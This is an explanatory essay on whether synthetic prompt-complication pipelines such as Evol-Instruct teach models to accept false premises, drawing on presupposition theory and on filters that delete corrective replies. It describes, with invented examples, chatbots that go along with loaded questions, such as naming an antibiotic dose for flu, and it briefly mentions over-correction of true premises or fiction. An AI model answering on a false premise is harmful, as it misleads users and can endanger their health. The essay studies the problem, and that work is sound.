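# Does training on synthetically complicated prompts teach models to accept false premises?

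## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Developers train chatbots partly on questions that other AI models have written. In one common procedure, a language model rewrites a simple prompt (the text a user gives to a model) into a harder one, a model answers the harder version, and the developer trains a new model on the pair. The rewriting can introduce a false assumption. If the answering model responds as if the assumption were true, the new model may learn to accept false assumptions generally, including ones that users actually believe.

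In an invented example, a rewriting model receives the prompt "How do bees make honey?" with instructions to make it more demanding. It returns "Explain how bees make honey, and why the queen collects less nectar in late summer than in spring." Only worker bees collect nectar, but the answering model writes three fluent paragraphs, the last of which explains that the queen forages less as the days shorten, to save energy for laying eggs. The text reads well, so the pair goes into the training set. Later, someone with a fever asks the finished chatbot which antibiotic clears up flu fastest. The chatbot names a drug and a dose, even though flu is caused by a virus and antibiotics do not act on viruses.

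The question about honey is the *seed prompt*, and the automatic procedure that makes it harder and collects an answer is a *complication pipeline*. A *presupposition* is something a question takes for granted without stating it, and a *false premise* is a presupposition that is not true. A *contestable premise* is one that informed people dispute or that the evidence does not settle. The rewrite would have contained one if it had asked why local honey relieves hay fever. A *corrective reply* tells the user that the premise is false or doubtful, whether or not it offers further help.

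### How a model learns to answer

A chat model starts out as a text predictor. In pretraining, a network learns from an enormous body of writing to guess the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The resulting base model only continues the text it receives, so after the question about flu it might add two more questions of the same sort, as a web page would. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, states that a base model "does not answer you."

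Those later stages are called post-training, and *supervised fine-tuning* usually comes first. The developer collects prompts with good replies and trains the model to reproduce the replies. People once wrote many of these replies. Hired labelers, for example, supplied the first examples for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (Türkoğlu, *Large Language Models*, 2026). Today models write most of them. According to Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, synthetic generation has "largely won" for this kind of data because strong models now write better replies than most people can at scale. This practice is a form of distillation, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues define in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) as training a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". Here the *teacher* is the model whose answers become training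 data, and the *student* is the model that trains on them.

The arithmetic of fine-tuning matters for what follows. Write s for the prompt and u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on for the tokens of the teacher's reply. Training adjusts the student so as to make this sum small:

−Σⱼ log p(uⱼ | s, u₁, …, uⱼ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to each token of the reply, given the prompt and the reply so far. The prompt appears only to the right of the bar, as a condition, so the student practises producing the reply but not the question. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an openly documented recipe from Amazon, masks out users' turns, system messages and tool output, which leaves 27 billion of its 44.5 billion fine-tuning tokens to count towards the training objective. The student therefore doesn't learn to write the false premise in a prompt. What it learns depends on how the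 teacher responded to that premise, and a corrective reply to the bee question would train it to correct false premises instead of accepting them.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on its own replies. The model attempts a prompt, often many times, and the developer scores the attempts and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from a second model trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. For mathematics and code, they often come from a program that checks the final answer or runs the tests, and are then called verifiable rewards. Such a check requires a right answer, which a prompt with a false premise may not have.

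Current recipes chain many such stages together. Chang and colleagues fine-tune on about nine million examples and then run seven stages of reinforcement learning. Course slides by Lambert and Timbers describe a further change in 2026, when developers began to train many specialist models and merge them back into one. NVIDIA did this for the larger of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The student model writes its own reply, a specialist model rates every token of it, and training raises the probability of tokens to which the specialist assigns a higher probability than the student does. NVIDIA calls these specialists teachers too, although they rate replies rather than write them as an ordinary teacher does. A tendency to accept false premises could presumably also pass from specialist to student this way.

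### Why developers use synthetic prompts

The reasons for using synthetic prompts are mostly practical. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024) complain in *WizardLM*, which introduced the rewriting method Evol-Instruct, that human annotation is slow and expensive, that annotators tire, and that people write mostly easy or moderate instructions, with too few hard ones. A model can write hundreds of thousands of hard prompts. Models also produce related kinds of data far more cheaply than people do. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human judgement of which reply is better costs a dollar or more, while the same judgement from a leading model costs less than a cent.

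Not every prompt in a modern dataset is synthetic. For its Trinity Large model, Arcee combined prompts written by people with instructions generated by stronger models (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). The developers of the open model Olmo 3 drew on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations (*Olmo 3*, 2025). But developers also reuse synthetic data that others have published. Chang and colleagues took every prompt and reply in their fine-tuning set from 17 public datasets, as released, and several of those already contained replies by models such as DeepSeek-R1. A flaw in one public dataset can therefore reach models whose developers never ran a complication pipeline.

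As a rule of thumb, Lambert writes, human preference data are noisy but not very biased, while synthetic preference data have little noise and a strong bias, with "tricky, unintended second-order effects on the model". He is writing about judgements between replies, but the same reasoning plausibly applies to prompts and answers. This kind of flaw deserves attention because a rewriting model that tends to produce loaded questions, combined with a teacher model that doesn't challenge them, would repeat the same mistake in the same direction. A careless annotator's mistakes are scattered and partly cancel out.

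### The four links

Spelled out, the claim is a chain of four statements:

1. *Rewriting:* complication pipelines add false or contestable premises that the seed prompts did not have.
2. *Answering:* teachers answer as if those premises were true, and the answers stay in the training data.
3. *Learning:* students trained on these data accept false or contestable premises more often than they otherwise would.
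4. *Transfer:* the habit carries over to the prompts of real users.

The claim holds only if all four links do. No published experiment appears to test the whole chain, so the evidence for each link has to come separately. If one link fails, the others may still be of interest. For example, even if rewriting prompts is harmless, a student model could still learn to accept false premises from mistaken questions that people wrote themselves, since datasets like that of *Olmo 3* include real conversations.

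The rewriting link would fail if an audit found false premises to be no more common in rewritten prompts than in their seeds. Counting flawed prompts in a finished dataset would not settle this, because the flaws may have come from the seeds. The audit would also have to distinguish false premises from missing ones. A rewritten geometry problem that omits a length it needs has a *missing premise*, and a careful solver will ask for the length, whereas the bee question has all its parts but one of them is wrong. Much of the available research concerns mathematics problems with missing conditions, and it is unclear how far its findings apply to false factual premises. Pipelines may also correct flaws that rewriting introduces. In *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024), the rewriting model finishes by reviewing its new prompt and correcting "any unreasonable parts".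 If a review like that caught nearly every false premise, the link would hold only for pipelines without such a review.

The answering link can fail in two ways. The teacher's answers might usually point out that queens do not forage, or they might accept the premise and a later filter might remove them. A filter can also make the problem worse if it classifies objections as failed answers, because it will then delete the corrective replies and keep the compliant ones. Testing the link therefore requires examining the filtered data as well as the teacher's answers. Using one model for both rewriting and answering, as Xu and colleagues did, may add to the problem. If a model wrote the question because it had the wrong information about which bees collect nectar, it will probably repeat the error when it answers. Rewriting and answering errors would then tend to occur on the same prompts, and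 the damage would be greater than the two error rates, measured separately, suggest.

The learning link depends on what "than they otherwise would" is compared with. A fine-tuned student will differ from the base model in many ways, most of them unrelated to premises. A student trained on seed prompts makes a better comparison, but those prompts are also shorter and easier. The cleanest comparison is with a student that had the same base model, the same teacher and equally difficult prompts whose premises are all true. If the two students accepted false premises equally often on new questions, the link would not hold. The test questions must concern facts that the student can demonstrably recall, because otherwise a failure to object may show only ignorance. They must also include questions with true premises to detect *over-correction*, which is objecting to a premise that is true. Without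 them, a student that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

The habit of accepting false premises might not transfer beyond prompts like those the student was trained on. A student might accept false premises in long, elaborate prompts and still correct the short question about flu. It might accept them about bees but not about medicine. Later training might also remove the habit before anyone uses the model, which is a real possibility when seven stages of reinforcement learning follow the fine-tuning. A test on more synthetic prompts from the same pipeline could not detect any of this. The link would be broken if students differed on synthetic questions but, once fully trained, did not differ on questions that people actually asked.

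### Rival hypotheses

One alternative is that the flawed prompts have no noticeable effect. They may be too small a share of the data to matter, or the student's other training may outweigh their effect. Students trained with and without the false premises would then behave alike, within measurement noise.

Complicated prompts might also make students *more* cautious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipeline produces a million prompts and 3% of them contain a false premise. If the teacher corrects one in ten of these, the student trains on 27,000 replies that accept a false premise and 3,000 that correct one. If the teacher instead corrects nine in ten of the same prompts, the student gets 27,000 examples of correction that the plain seed prompts would never have provided. If this hypothesis is right, the student will correct premises more often after training, and may also over-correct.

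A third possibility is that the cause is the teacher model rather than the prompts. Some teachers may answer every prompt in an agreeable, unquestioning manner, and the student may learn that manner even from answers to sound questions. If so, changing the teacher while keeping the prompts would change how often the student accepts false premises, and fixing the prompts while keeping the teacher would have no effect. Developers already vary the two separately, for other reasons. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that, for the math and science part of its fine-tuning data, NVIDIA kept an earlier model's problem sets and generated new answers with a different teacher, Kimi K3. The developers of Olmo 3 likewise replaced old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses with new ones from GPT-4.1.

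A hypothesis closely related to the teacher hypothesis is that the harm comes from a lack of objections in the training data. If every question in the training set has a confident answer, the student model has no examples from which to learn when to object, even if no prompt contains a false premise. Some developers share this worry. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the company PleIAs and several universities describe a corpus of synthetic questions built from Wikipedia articles. They deliberately aimed 20% of the question-and-answer rows at a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because they argue that without such rows a model trained on the corpus learns "to always answer". This hypothesis implies keeping a good number of prompts with false premises and attaching corrective replies, which is almost the opposite of filtering them out, as the original claim would suggest.

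## What makes a premise false, and what should a reply do about it?

Developers have to recognise a false premise before they can filter it out or attach a correction, and this is harder than recognising a false statement. The question about the queen bee asks why she collects less nectar in late summer than in spring, and the reader has to notice the unstated assumption that she collects some in spring. Philosophers and linguists have argued about such assumptions for more than a century, and their theories also bear on what a good reply should do.

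### The king of France

The argument began with sentences about things that do not exist. In *On Denoting*, Russell (1905) considered the sentence "the King of France is bald" when France had no king. He thought it "plainly false", though some theories of the day implied that it was nonsense because it was about nobody. On his analysis, a person who says it claims that France has a king, that it has only one, and that whoever is king of France is bald. The first claim is false, so the whole sentence is false.

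Strawson, in *Logico-Linguistic Papers*, agreed that all three conditions must hold if the speaker is to say something true, but he denied that the speaker asserts all three. The same sentence can be used to make a true statement in one king's reign and a false one in the next. When there is no king, the speaker fails to refer to anyone, and so says nothing that could be true or false. Cohen (2008), in the course handout *Strawson*, explains that for Russell the sentence *entails* that there is a king, so it is false if there is none, whereas for Strawson it *presupposes* a king, so without one it is neither true nor false. Cohen thinks these gaps between true and false are the main weakness of Strawson's theory, because we expect a sentence's meaning to determine when it is true.

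Something is wrong with the sentence whichever side of this dispute is right, but the dispute explains why a plain "no" is a poor correction. Russell observed that the king of France appears neither on a list of bald things nor on a list of things that are not bald. His solution was that "the king of France is not bald" has two readings. It can mean that there is a king and he has hair, which is false, or that there is no such person as a bald king of France, which is true. Someone who asks whether the king is bald and hears "no" will probably think that he has hair.

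### Words that carry premises

Presuppositions usually come from particular words or constructions, which linguists call *triggers*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists ten kinds as a small sample. Five of the triggers below come from that list. The sixth is "why", because someone who asks why something is true presupposes that it is true. All six premises below are false.

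| Trigger | Example | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description ("the …") | How old is the king of France? | France has a king. |
| Verb of stopping or continuing | When did Switzerland stop using the euro? | Switzerland once used the euro. |
| Cleft ("it was … who") | Was it Neil Armstrong who first walked on Mars? | Somebody has walked on Mars. |
| Factive verb ("know", "regret") | Did Einstein regret failing mathematics at school? | Einstein failed mathematics at school. |
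| Clause of time | What did Napoleon do after he won at Waterloo? | Napoleon won at Waterloo. |
| "Why" question | Why do goldfish forget everything within seconds? | Goldfish forget everything within seconds. |

Presuppositions, unlike ordinary implications, survive when a sentence is denied or questioned. "Switzerland has stopped using the euro" implies that the Swiss once used it and that they do not use it now. "Switzerland has not stopped using the euro" drops the implication about the present but keeps the one about the past. So do "Has Switzerland stopped using the euro?", "Perhaps Switzerland has stopped using the euro" and "If Switzerland has stopped using the euro, prices will rise". Linguists call this *projection* and use it as a test for presuppositions. A rewriting model that turns a loaded statement into a question, or puts "perhaps" in front of it, therefore keeps the premise.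 Explicitly denying the premise removes it, as in "Switzerland hasn't stopped using the euro, because it never started."

The test is harder to apply to longer sentences. "If John misses the last train, his brother will drive him home" takes it for granted that he has a brother. "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" seems to presuppose only that he has a wetsuit if he dives. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 120 people read 90 such sentences and rate how likely the presupposed fact was. People drew on general plausibility and context as well as the wording, and theorists have still not agreed on a rule. Two careful auditors could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about what a complicated prompt presupposes.

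Some premises have no obvious trigger. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022), a collection of questions from Reddit, includes one that asks how martial artists punch a cement block without breaking a hand. The asker assumes that the block is strong, but no word in the question marks that assumption, so a search for trigger words would miss it.

### Common ground and accommodation

Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, moved the discussion from sentences to what speakers take for granted, and in particular what they take to be shared. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say that she will be in town tomorrow. Both men know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she instead sends one message to them both, her visit becomes *common ground*. Stalnaker defines a proposition as common ground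 when everyone in the conversation accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. Accepting a proposition means treating it as true for some reason, which may or may not be that one believes it. For example, a juror who presumes that the defendant is innocent accepts it without necessarily believing it.

The formal version uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. Let c, the *context set*, contain every world in which the whole common ground is true, and let p contain every world in which a given presupposition is true. A sentence that presupposes p is usable only if

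c ⊆ p

which means that the common ground already rules out every world where p is false. If the hearers accept what the speaker then asserts, they remove from c the worlds in which the assertion is false.

An example that von Fintel (2006), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, takes over from Stalnaker shows the rule at work. Phoebe tells her colleagues that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her cat from the vet. Suppose for simplicity that there are only three worlds. In w₁ she has a cat and has to pick it up; in w₂ she has a cat that is safely at home; in w₃ she has no cat. Her colleagues know nothing about her pets, so c = {w₁, w₂, w₃}. Her sentence presupposes that she has a cat, so p = {w₁, w₂}. Since w₃ is in c but not in p, the sentence ought to be unusable. In practice nobody objects. The colleagues quietly replace c with

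c ∩ p = {w₁, w₂}

and then take in what she asserted, which leaves {w₁}. That quiet replacement is *accommodation*, or accepting an unstated presupposition so that the conversation can go on.

The name comes from Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*. He compared conversation with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, which require four. In conversation, by contrast, if someone says something that needs a missing presupposition, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, within certain limits and "provided that nobody objects". The hearer's silence therefore helps establish it. A chatbot's fluent answer to a loaded question does more to establish the premise than silence would, because the answer builds on it.

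Critics have complained that accommodation makes the theory impossible to refute, because people mention sisters, cats and daughters to strangers all the time and the theory can explain away every such case. Von Fintel replies mainly that the common ground has to contain the presupposition when hearers take in the assertion, which is just after they hear it, so they have had a chance to adjust. The theory also has limits that one can check. "Tonight Sam is having dinner in New York too" sounds odd out of the blue, even though everyone knows that millions of other people are having dinner in New York. The word "too" needs a particular person whom the conversation has already brought up, and hearers can't supply one afterwards, however willing they are.

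### Why hearers go along, and when they shouldn't

Accommodation is usually cooperative. In a passage von Fintel quotes, the philosopher Richmond Thomason compares it to holding a door for someone, because the hearer sees what the speaker is trying to do and removes an obstacle. According to von Fintel, hearers accommodate when they have no view on the matter and trust the speaker to know, or when they think the point is irrelevant and not worth an interruption.

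It makes sense to trust Phoebe about her cat, because she knows whether she has one. A chatbot should likewise trust a user who asks what to cook for "my daughter, who can't eat gluten". It can't check whether the daughter exists, and it would be useless if it asked for proof. Premises about bees or antibiotics are different, because the user has no special authority on them and, by asking, has usually shown that they know less than they would like. A model that never accommodated a premise would therefore be no better than one that always did, and good behaviour requires separating premises on which the user is the best authority from those the model has grounds to doubt.

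Plausibility also matters. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) point out in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* that hearers are less likely to go along with "I have to take my penguin to the vet" than the same sentence about a dog. Controversial claims are also harder to accommodate, although Benbaji-Elhadad and Doron note in *How is presupposition accommodation constrained, again?* that this does not obviously follow from the standard theory.

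We can use the formalism to see what goes wrong when a novice puts the bee question to a beekeeper. The novice believes that queens forage and the beekeeper doesn't, so neither the premise nor its negation is common ground. Stalnaker calls such a context *defective*, because the two people presuppose different things. If it were common ground that queens don't forage, c ∩ p would be empty, and accommodation would leave nothing to talk about. Here, though, c contains some worlds where queens forage, so the beekeeper could accommodate the premise. But the actual world lies outside p, so accommodating would discard it, and an explanation about queens saving their energy for laying eggs might then be excellent biology only in worlds other than ours.

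Stalnaker describes three ways to respond to a false presupposition. When Alice looks at Bob's baby daughter and asks, "How old is he?", Bob can say that the baby is a girl, or he can answer "She is ten months old" and leave Alice to correct her own assumption. In another example, Alice says that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher, but Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier. Since Alice only wanted to pick out the man, Bob may accept the premise without believing it and not correct her.

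All three responses are reasonable between people, but they complicate the labeling of replies. For example, an answer to the bee question might explain why *workers* collect less nectar in late summer and never mention the queen. Like Bob's "she", this answer neither accepts the false premise nor says it is false, so it is not a corrective reply in the strict sense. A user who wasn't reading closely might miss the change. The results of studies that sort replies into "accepted" and "corrected" will depend partly on how researchers classify such answers.

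### When a question has no true answer

Only statements can be true or false, so questions need a slightly different definition. *The Logic of Questions and Answers* (Belnap and Steel, 1976) gives the standard one, in which a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. Direct answers to the question about which antibiotic clears up flu fastest, such as "amoxicillin does" or "doxycycline does", can be true only if some antibiotic clears up flu. None does, so every direct answer is false, and a chatbot that compares the drugs will be wrong however carefully it does so.

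In 1978 Jerrold Kaplan considered how programs that answered questions from databases should reply to questions with false premises. Suppose a university official asks such a program which students failed a certain course last spring, when the university did not offer the course. The program searches the records, finds no names and prints "None". That is accurate, but it leaves the official believing that everybody passed. As Yu and colleagues summarise Kaplan's view, the adequate and unambiguous answer to such a question is the negated presupposition, which he called a corrective indirect response. Here it would be "The university did not offer that course last spring." This avoids the ambiguity of the bare "no" about the bald king because it identifies which part of the question is wrong.

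Kaplan's answer is a minimum, because the person with flu wants to get better and needs to know more than that no antibiotic will help. A fuller reply would explain why antibiotics won't help, mention that antiviral drugs exist and work best early in the illness, and say which symptoms mean they should see a doctor. Refusing to answer without giving a reason falls short of even that minimum, because it leaves the false belief in place.

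### Other flaws that look similar

A false premise is one of several problems a prompt can have, and each calls for a different reply.

When a premise is contestable, flatly denying it can be as much of a mistake as accepting it. If someone asks why local honey relieves hay fever, the reply should say that it is uncertain whether it does, describe the evidence, and perhaps give the mechanism that advocates propose, labelled as a proposal. In von Fintel's account, hearers accommodate only what they would not want to debate, and a disputed claim belongs on "the open agenda", so a good reply presents it as open to debate. This takes more judgement than correcting a plain error, because the reply has to convey how strong the doubt is.

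A missing premise calls for a different reply. If someone asks "One side of a rectangle is 5 cm long. What is its area?", the area could be 10 square centimetres or 50. A good reply can ask for the length of the other side and also give the area as 5 times that length. Stalnaker describes a parallel case, in which Alice gestures towards several women and says "She is the senior senator from California." Bob can't see which woman she means. He can tell that Alice is presupposing something, but not what it is, so he has nothing definite to accept.

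The difference between false and missing premises affects how far research on mathematics problems can support claims about factual ones. When a premise is false, the hearer knows what the speaker has assumed and has to reject it using knowledge from outside the question. When a premise is missing, the hearer has to notice that the question does not determine an answer, which may require no outside facts. A model could be good at one task and bad at the other. In both, the easiest reply is a confident answer, whether the model assumes that a queen forages or that a missing side is 4 cm. If training on synthetic prompts makes models generally reluctant to interrupt, the effect should appear in both tasks. But if it damages only fact-checking, experiments with incomplete geometry problems will not detect it.

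Researchers often group questions with missing, ambiguous or contradictory conditions together as *invalid questions*, meaning questions with no well-defined answer. Those with contradictory conditions are the closest to questions with false premises. For example, a request for the area of a triangle with sides of 2, 3 and 10 cm presupposes that such a triangle exists, and the reply should say that it can't, because the two shorter sides add up to less than the third. A solver can find this flaw using only the numbers in the question and a rule of geometry, but finding the flaw in the bee question requires knowing which bees forage.

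A nonsensical premise could not be true under any circumstances. "Which is heavier, Tuesday or the number seven?" assumes that days and numbers have weights. A helpful reply says that the question doesn't make sense and offers a likely intended meaning if there is one. Such questions are easy to write and spot, so success on them is weak evidence that a model would catch a plausible mistake about flu.

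Finally, some prompts contain false propositions on purpose. A user may ask how a hive would change if queens collected nectar, or request a story about the present king of France. The word "if" or "story" shows that the proposition is to be accepted for the purposes of the request and need not be believed. A good reply accepts it, and a correction would be pedantic. Dataset audits have to separate these prompts from the flawed ones, or the count of false premises will be too high. Data for training a model to object to false premises should include some of these prompts, because otherwise the model may learn to object to fiction and hypotheticals too. A request for a persuasive essay on why vaccines cause autism is a borderline case, because a reader might later mistake the essay for factual information.

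### How people deal with false premises

People often miss a false premise even when they know the fact that contradicts it. In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), Erickson and Mattson asked people a series of questions, some of which contained a wrong name, and afterwards checked who knew the correct facts. One question was "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Roughly four in five of those who knew that the ark was Noah's still answered "two". This effect, now known as the Moses illusion, occurs only when the substitute resembles the original, and hardly anybody is fooled if the question names Nixon. Sieker and colleagues cite the experiment among evidence that people process presupposed material faster and more shallowly than what a sentence asserts.

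Elizabeth Loftus found that a false premise can also affect what people remember after the conversation ends. For *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975), she showed 150 students a short film of a car accident. She then asked half of them how fast the white sports car was going "when it passed the barn while traveling along the country road", although the film contained no barn. The other half got the same question without the mention of a barn. A week later, 17% of the students whose question mentioned a barn said they had seen one, compared with 3% of the others.

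Merely mentioning a barn might have had this effect, so another experiment in the same paper compared mentioning an object with presupposing it. One group of students answered questions that presupposed objects absent from the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A second group answered direct questions about the same objects, such as "Did you see a school bus?", and a third answered neither kind. When Loftus asked about the objects a week later, students claimed to have seen them 29% of the time after the presupposing questions, 16% after the direct ones and 8% after neither.

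Bob could safely ignore the martini because he would still know that the glass held Perrier. But some of Loftus's students accepted a barn to answer a question about speed and ended up believing it was there. Since people accept false premises this often, human labelers would presumably accept some in the replies they write. So a chatbot that accepts false premises didn't necessarily learn to do so from synthetic data.

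## How do pipelines complicate prompts, and where can a false premise get in?

Many pipelines that complicate prompts are based on Evol-Instruct, which Xu and colleagues published in 2023. Its rewriting step can add a false premise to a prompt, and its filter can then delete replies in which the model objects to the premise.

### Evol-Instruct step by step

Xu and colleagues started with the 52,000 prompts of Alpaca, a dataset that a model had generated from 175 examples written by people. In each round, their program picked one of six rewriting requests at random for each prompt and sent the prompt and request to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Five of the requests are to make the prompt more complex by adding a constraint, widening or deepening the question, making general concepts more specific, requiring more steps of reasoning, or adding data such as a table or code. The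 sixth is to write a new prompt in the same domain that is "even more rare".

GPT-3.5 Turbo then answered the rewritten prompt. It received only that prompt, without the seed or any instruction to check the prompt's assumptions. If a rewrite failed the filter, the old version went back into the pool for another try in the next round. Four rounds took about 624,000 calls to the model and produced 250,000 prompts, from which the researchers drew 70,000 to fine-tune LLaMA, an open model from Meta.

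Each round starts from the previous round's output, so a false premise that enters early can stay. Only the sixth request discards the old prompt, and the chance that it isn't picked in any of the three rounds after the first is about 58%, or (5/6)³. The final dataset combines the seeds with the prompts from every round, so a mistake from round one could appear in four versions of a prompt, each with its own compliant answer, unless a later rewrite drops it.

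### A premise for every operation

Any of the six requests can introduce a false premise. Each rewrite below is an invented example that starts from the seed "Tell me about the Great Wall of China" and contains a false premise.

| Request | Possible rewrite | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constraint | Tell me about the Great Wall of China, but cover only the stretches that astronauts could see from the Moon. | Some stretches are visible from the Moon. |
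| Deepen | Tell me about the Great Wall of China and explain why it stopped every invasion from the north. | It stopped every invasion from the north. |
| Make specific | Tell me about the part of the Great Wall of China that Marco Polo described in his *Travels*. | Marco Polo described the wall. |
| More reasoning steps | Tell me about the Great Wall of China. First estimate how many bricks the first emperor needed for the whole wall. | The first emperor built the whole wall, in brick. |
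| Add data | Tell me about the Great Wall of China, using this table. (One row dates the Badaling section to 221 BC.) | The Badaling section is that old. |
| Invent a rarer prompt | Why does Hadrian's Wall follow today's border between England and Scotland? | It follows the border. |

The risk probably differs between requests. Many constraints, such as a limit of 100 words, add no factual premise. Making a prompt more specific is riskier, because the rewriting model has to supply a fact about the wall and may invent one if it doesn't know any. Added data are harmless when they describe the user's own affairs, such as last month's sales at an imaginary shop, but a table of historical dates can be wrong. Asking for something rarer pushes the model towards subjects it has presumably read little about.

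### Harder, but still reasonable

Under the deepening requests, the model must make the prompt "a bit harder" for systems such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 to handle, but the result "must be reasonable" and people must be able to understand and answer it. These aims can conflict, because adding a false premise is a simple way to make a question harder. The wording doesn't define "reasonable" as true, so a model could easily treat a premise as reasonable if it is merely plausible. False premises are dangerous when they are plausible, as the Moses illusion shows.

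The deepening requests also limit each rewrite to 10 to 20 added words. Xu and colleagues wanted difficulty to rise gradually because they feared that a training set full of extremely complex prompts would make the student generalise worse. The limit restricts how many premises one round can add, but it may also lead the rewriting model to presuppose things instead of stating them, since that takes fewer words. The rewrite about the queen bee adds 13 words to its seed, enough both to introduce the claim that she collects nectar and to ask why she collects less of it in late summer.

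Some of the paper's illustrations have faulty premises. Its opening figure shows prompts derived from "1+1=?", including "How many times faster is light than sound in a vacuum?" Sound does not travel in a vacuum, so the obvious reading has no true answer. A charitable reader could apply "in a vacuum" to light alone and answer that light is roughly 870,000 times faster than sound in air. Another prompt is about how to prove 1 + 1 = 2 "in the Goldbach Conjecture", but the conjecture is about writing even numbers greater than 2 as sums of two primes and contains no such statement. In a third, you have one apple and someone gives you "another banana", which is a harmless slip because the sum is clear even though no first banana was mentioned.

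The paper's appendix includes a subtler case, in a request to add data to a prompt about shoppers. The prompt proposes using the formula for conditional probability, P(A|B) = P(A ∩ B)/P(B), to find how likely a customer is to buy from the same store again. It defines A as a customer making a repeat purchase and B as a customer making a purchase from the same store again. These are the same event, so the formula always gives 1. The false premise is that this calculation is informative, and a teacher could write a page of correct-looking code without identifying the error.

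These examples show that the problem occurs but not how often. Xu and colleagues foresaw something like it, warning in their 2023 preprint that Evol-Instruct could generate "unethical, harmful, or misleading instructions".

Developers still had good reasons to use the method. When ChatGPT graded the difficulty of prompts from 1 to 10, the average rose from 3.0 for Alpaca to 7.1 after four rounds, and human graders gave similar scores. Student models trained on prompts from later rounds also had higher average scores across nine benchmarks.

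One of those benchmarks, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Xu and colleagues trained a comparison model on 70,000 plain Alpaca-style prompts, using the same base model and answers from ChatGPT. It scored 41.6 on TruthfulQA, while the student trained on rewritten prompts scored 50.6. With Mistral 7B as the base model instead, the scores were 43.9 and 51.8. So the rewritten prompts did not make these students more likely to repeat falsehoods in general. But TruthfulQA does not specifically measure whether a model accepts false premises, and the two sets of prompts also differed in length and difficulty. A larger benefit from the other differences could hide a harmful effect of the premises.

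Small risks add up over several rounds, as an invented calculation shows. Suppose that four rounds add six premises to a prompt, and each has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is false is

1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.167

or 16.7%. A review that cut the risk for each premise to 1% would reduce this to 5.9%. In practice, errors would probably cluster, because a model that is confused about bees may add three false premises about bees to the same prompt. For the same error rate per premise, clustering means that fewer prompts are flawed, but those that are flawed contain more errors.

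### What went wrong with 200 maths problems

*Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* includes a closer look at what rewriting does to prompts. Its method, Auto Evol-Instruct, replaces the six fixed requests with a general procedure. The model lists ways to make a prompt harder, plans which to use, rewrites the prompt with the usual limit of 10 to 20 extra words, and reviews the result for unreasonable parts. The researchers tried this procedure on 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and had a language model look for faults. They describe nine kinds of fault, with an example of each, but do not say how common the faults were.

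Several of the examples contradict themselves. In one problem, some barn owls hoot 10 times a minute and others 5, yet "each owl makes 7 hoot sounds per minute". In a problem about shoes, $120 is the price before a 30% discount in one sentence and after it in another. Another rewrite replaces a question about a father's age with a statement about an undefined quantity X. Some rewrites are merely absurd, such as one in which a man may eat crackers only while blindfolded, standing on one foot and reciting the alphabet backwards.

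The rewriting model had already reviewed these prompts, so self-review doesn't catch everything. The second model's review was unreliable too. In a problem about a restaurant's food order, it attributed two conflicting prices for chicken to the rewrite, although the previous version already contained both, perhaps because of an earlier round. It also missed a new error. The rewrite includes an equation that converts a price per pound into a price per kilogram by multiplying by 0.45 instead of dividing, so a tonne of beef costs $3,600 instead of about $17,600. This is a false premise in the full sense, and the prompt instructs the solver to use it.

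The results come from tests of contradictions within a prompt, not factual errors, so they do not show how well self-review would work on factual premises. They do give reason to doubt that the words "must be reasonable" are enough.

### Filters that delete objections

Evol-Instruct's filter treats a rewrite as failed if ChatGPT judges that the new prompt adds nothing to the old one, if the new prompt copies phrases from the rewriting request, such as "rewritten prompt", or if the reply consists only of punctuation and very common words. A rewrite also fails if the reply contains the word "sorry" and runs to fewer than 80 words, which Xu and colleagues took as a sign that the model was struggling to answer. None of these rules checks whether the prompt's premises are true, and a fluent answer about the foraging queen would pass them all.

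The rule about "sorry" is a sensible way to remove prompts that a model cannot answer, but it also removes some good corrections, mostly brief and polite ones. Suppose the teacher replies to the bee question, "I'm sorry, but queens don't collect nectar. Only worker bees do." The filter would delete this reply, though it is almost exactly the minimal correction that Kaplan recommended. It would keep the same correction without the apology, or an apologetic one of 80 words or more that explained how the colony divides its work.

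The following invented example shows the effect on a dataset. Suppose that a pipeline produces 150 prompts with false premises, and the teacher corrects the premise in 60 replies and accepts it in 90. The filter then deletes half of the corrections and none of the compliant replies:

| | Corrects the premise | Accepts the premise | Share that accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 60 | 90 | 60% |
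| After the filter | 30 | 90 | 75% |

The filter adds no new compliant replies and reduces the number of flawed prompts from 150 to 120. But the student now trains on three acceptances for every correction, instead of three for every two. Whether this matters depends on how much the student learns from the corrections. The figures also don't include the next step, in which the pipeline rewrites the old versions of the 30 deleted prompts again and may add a new false premise that the teacher accepts.

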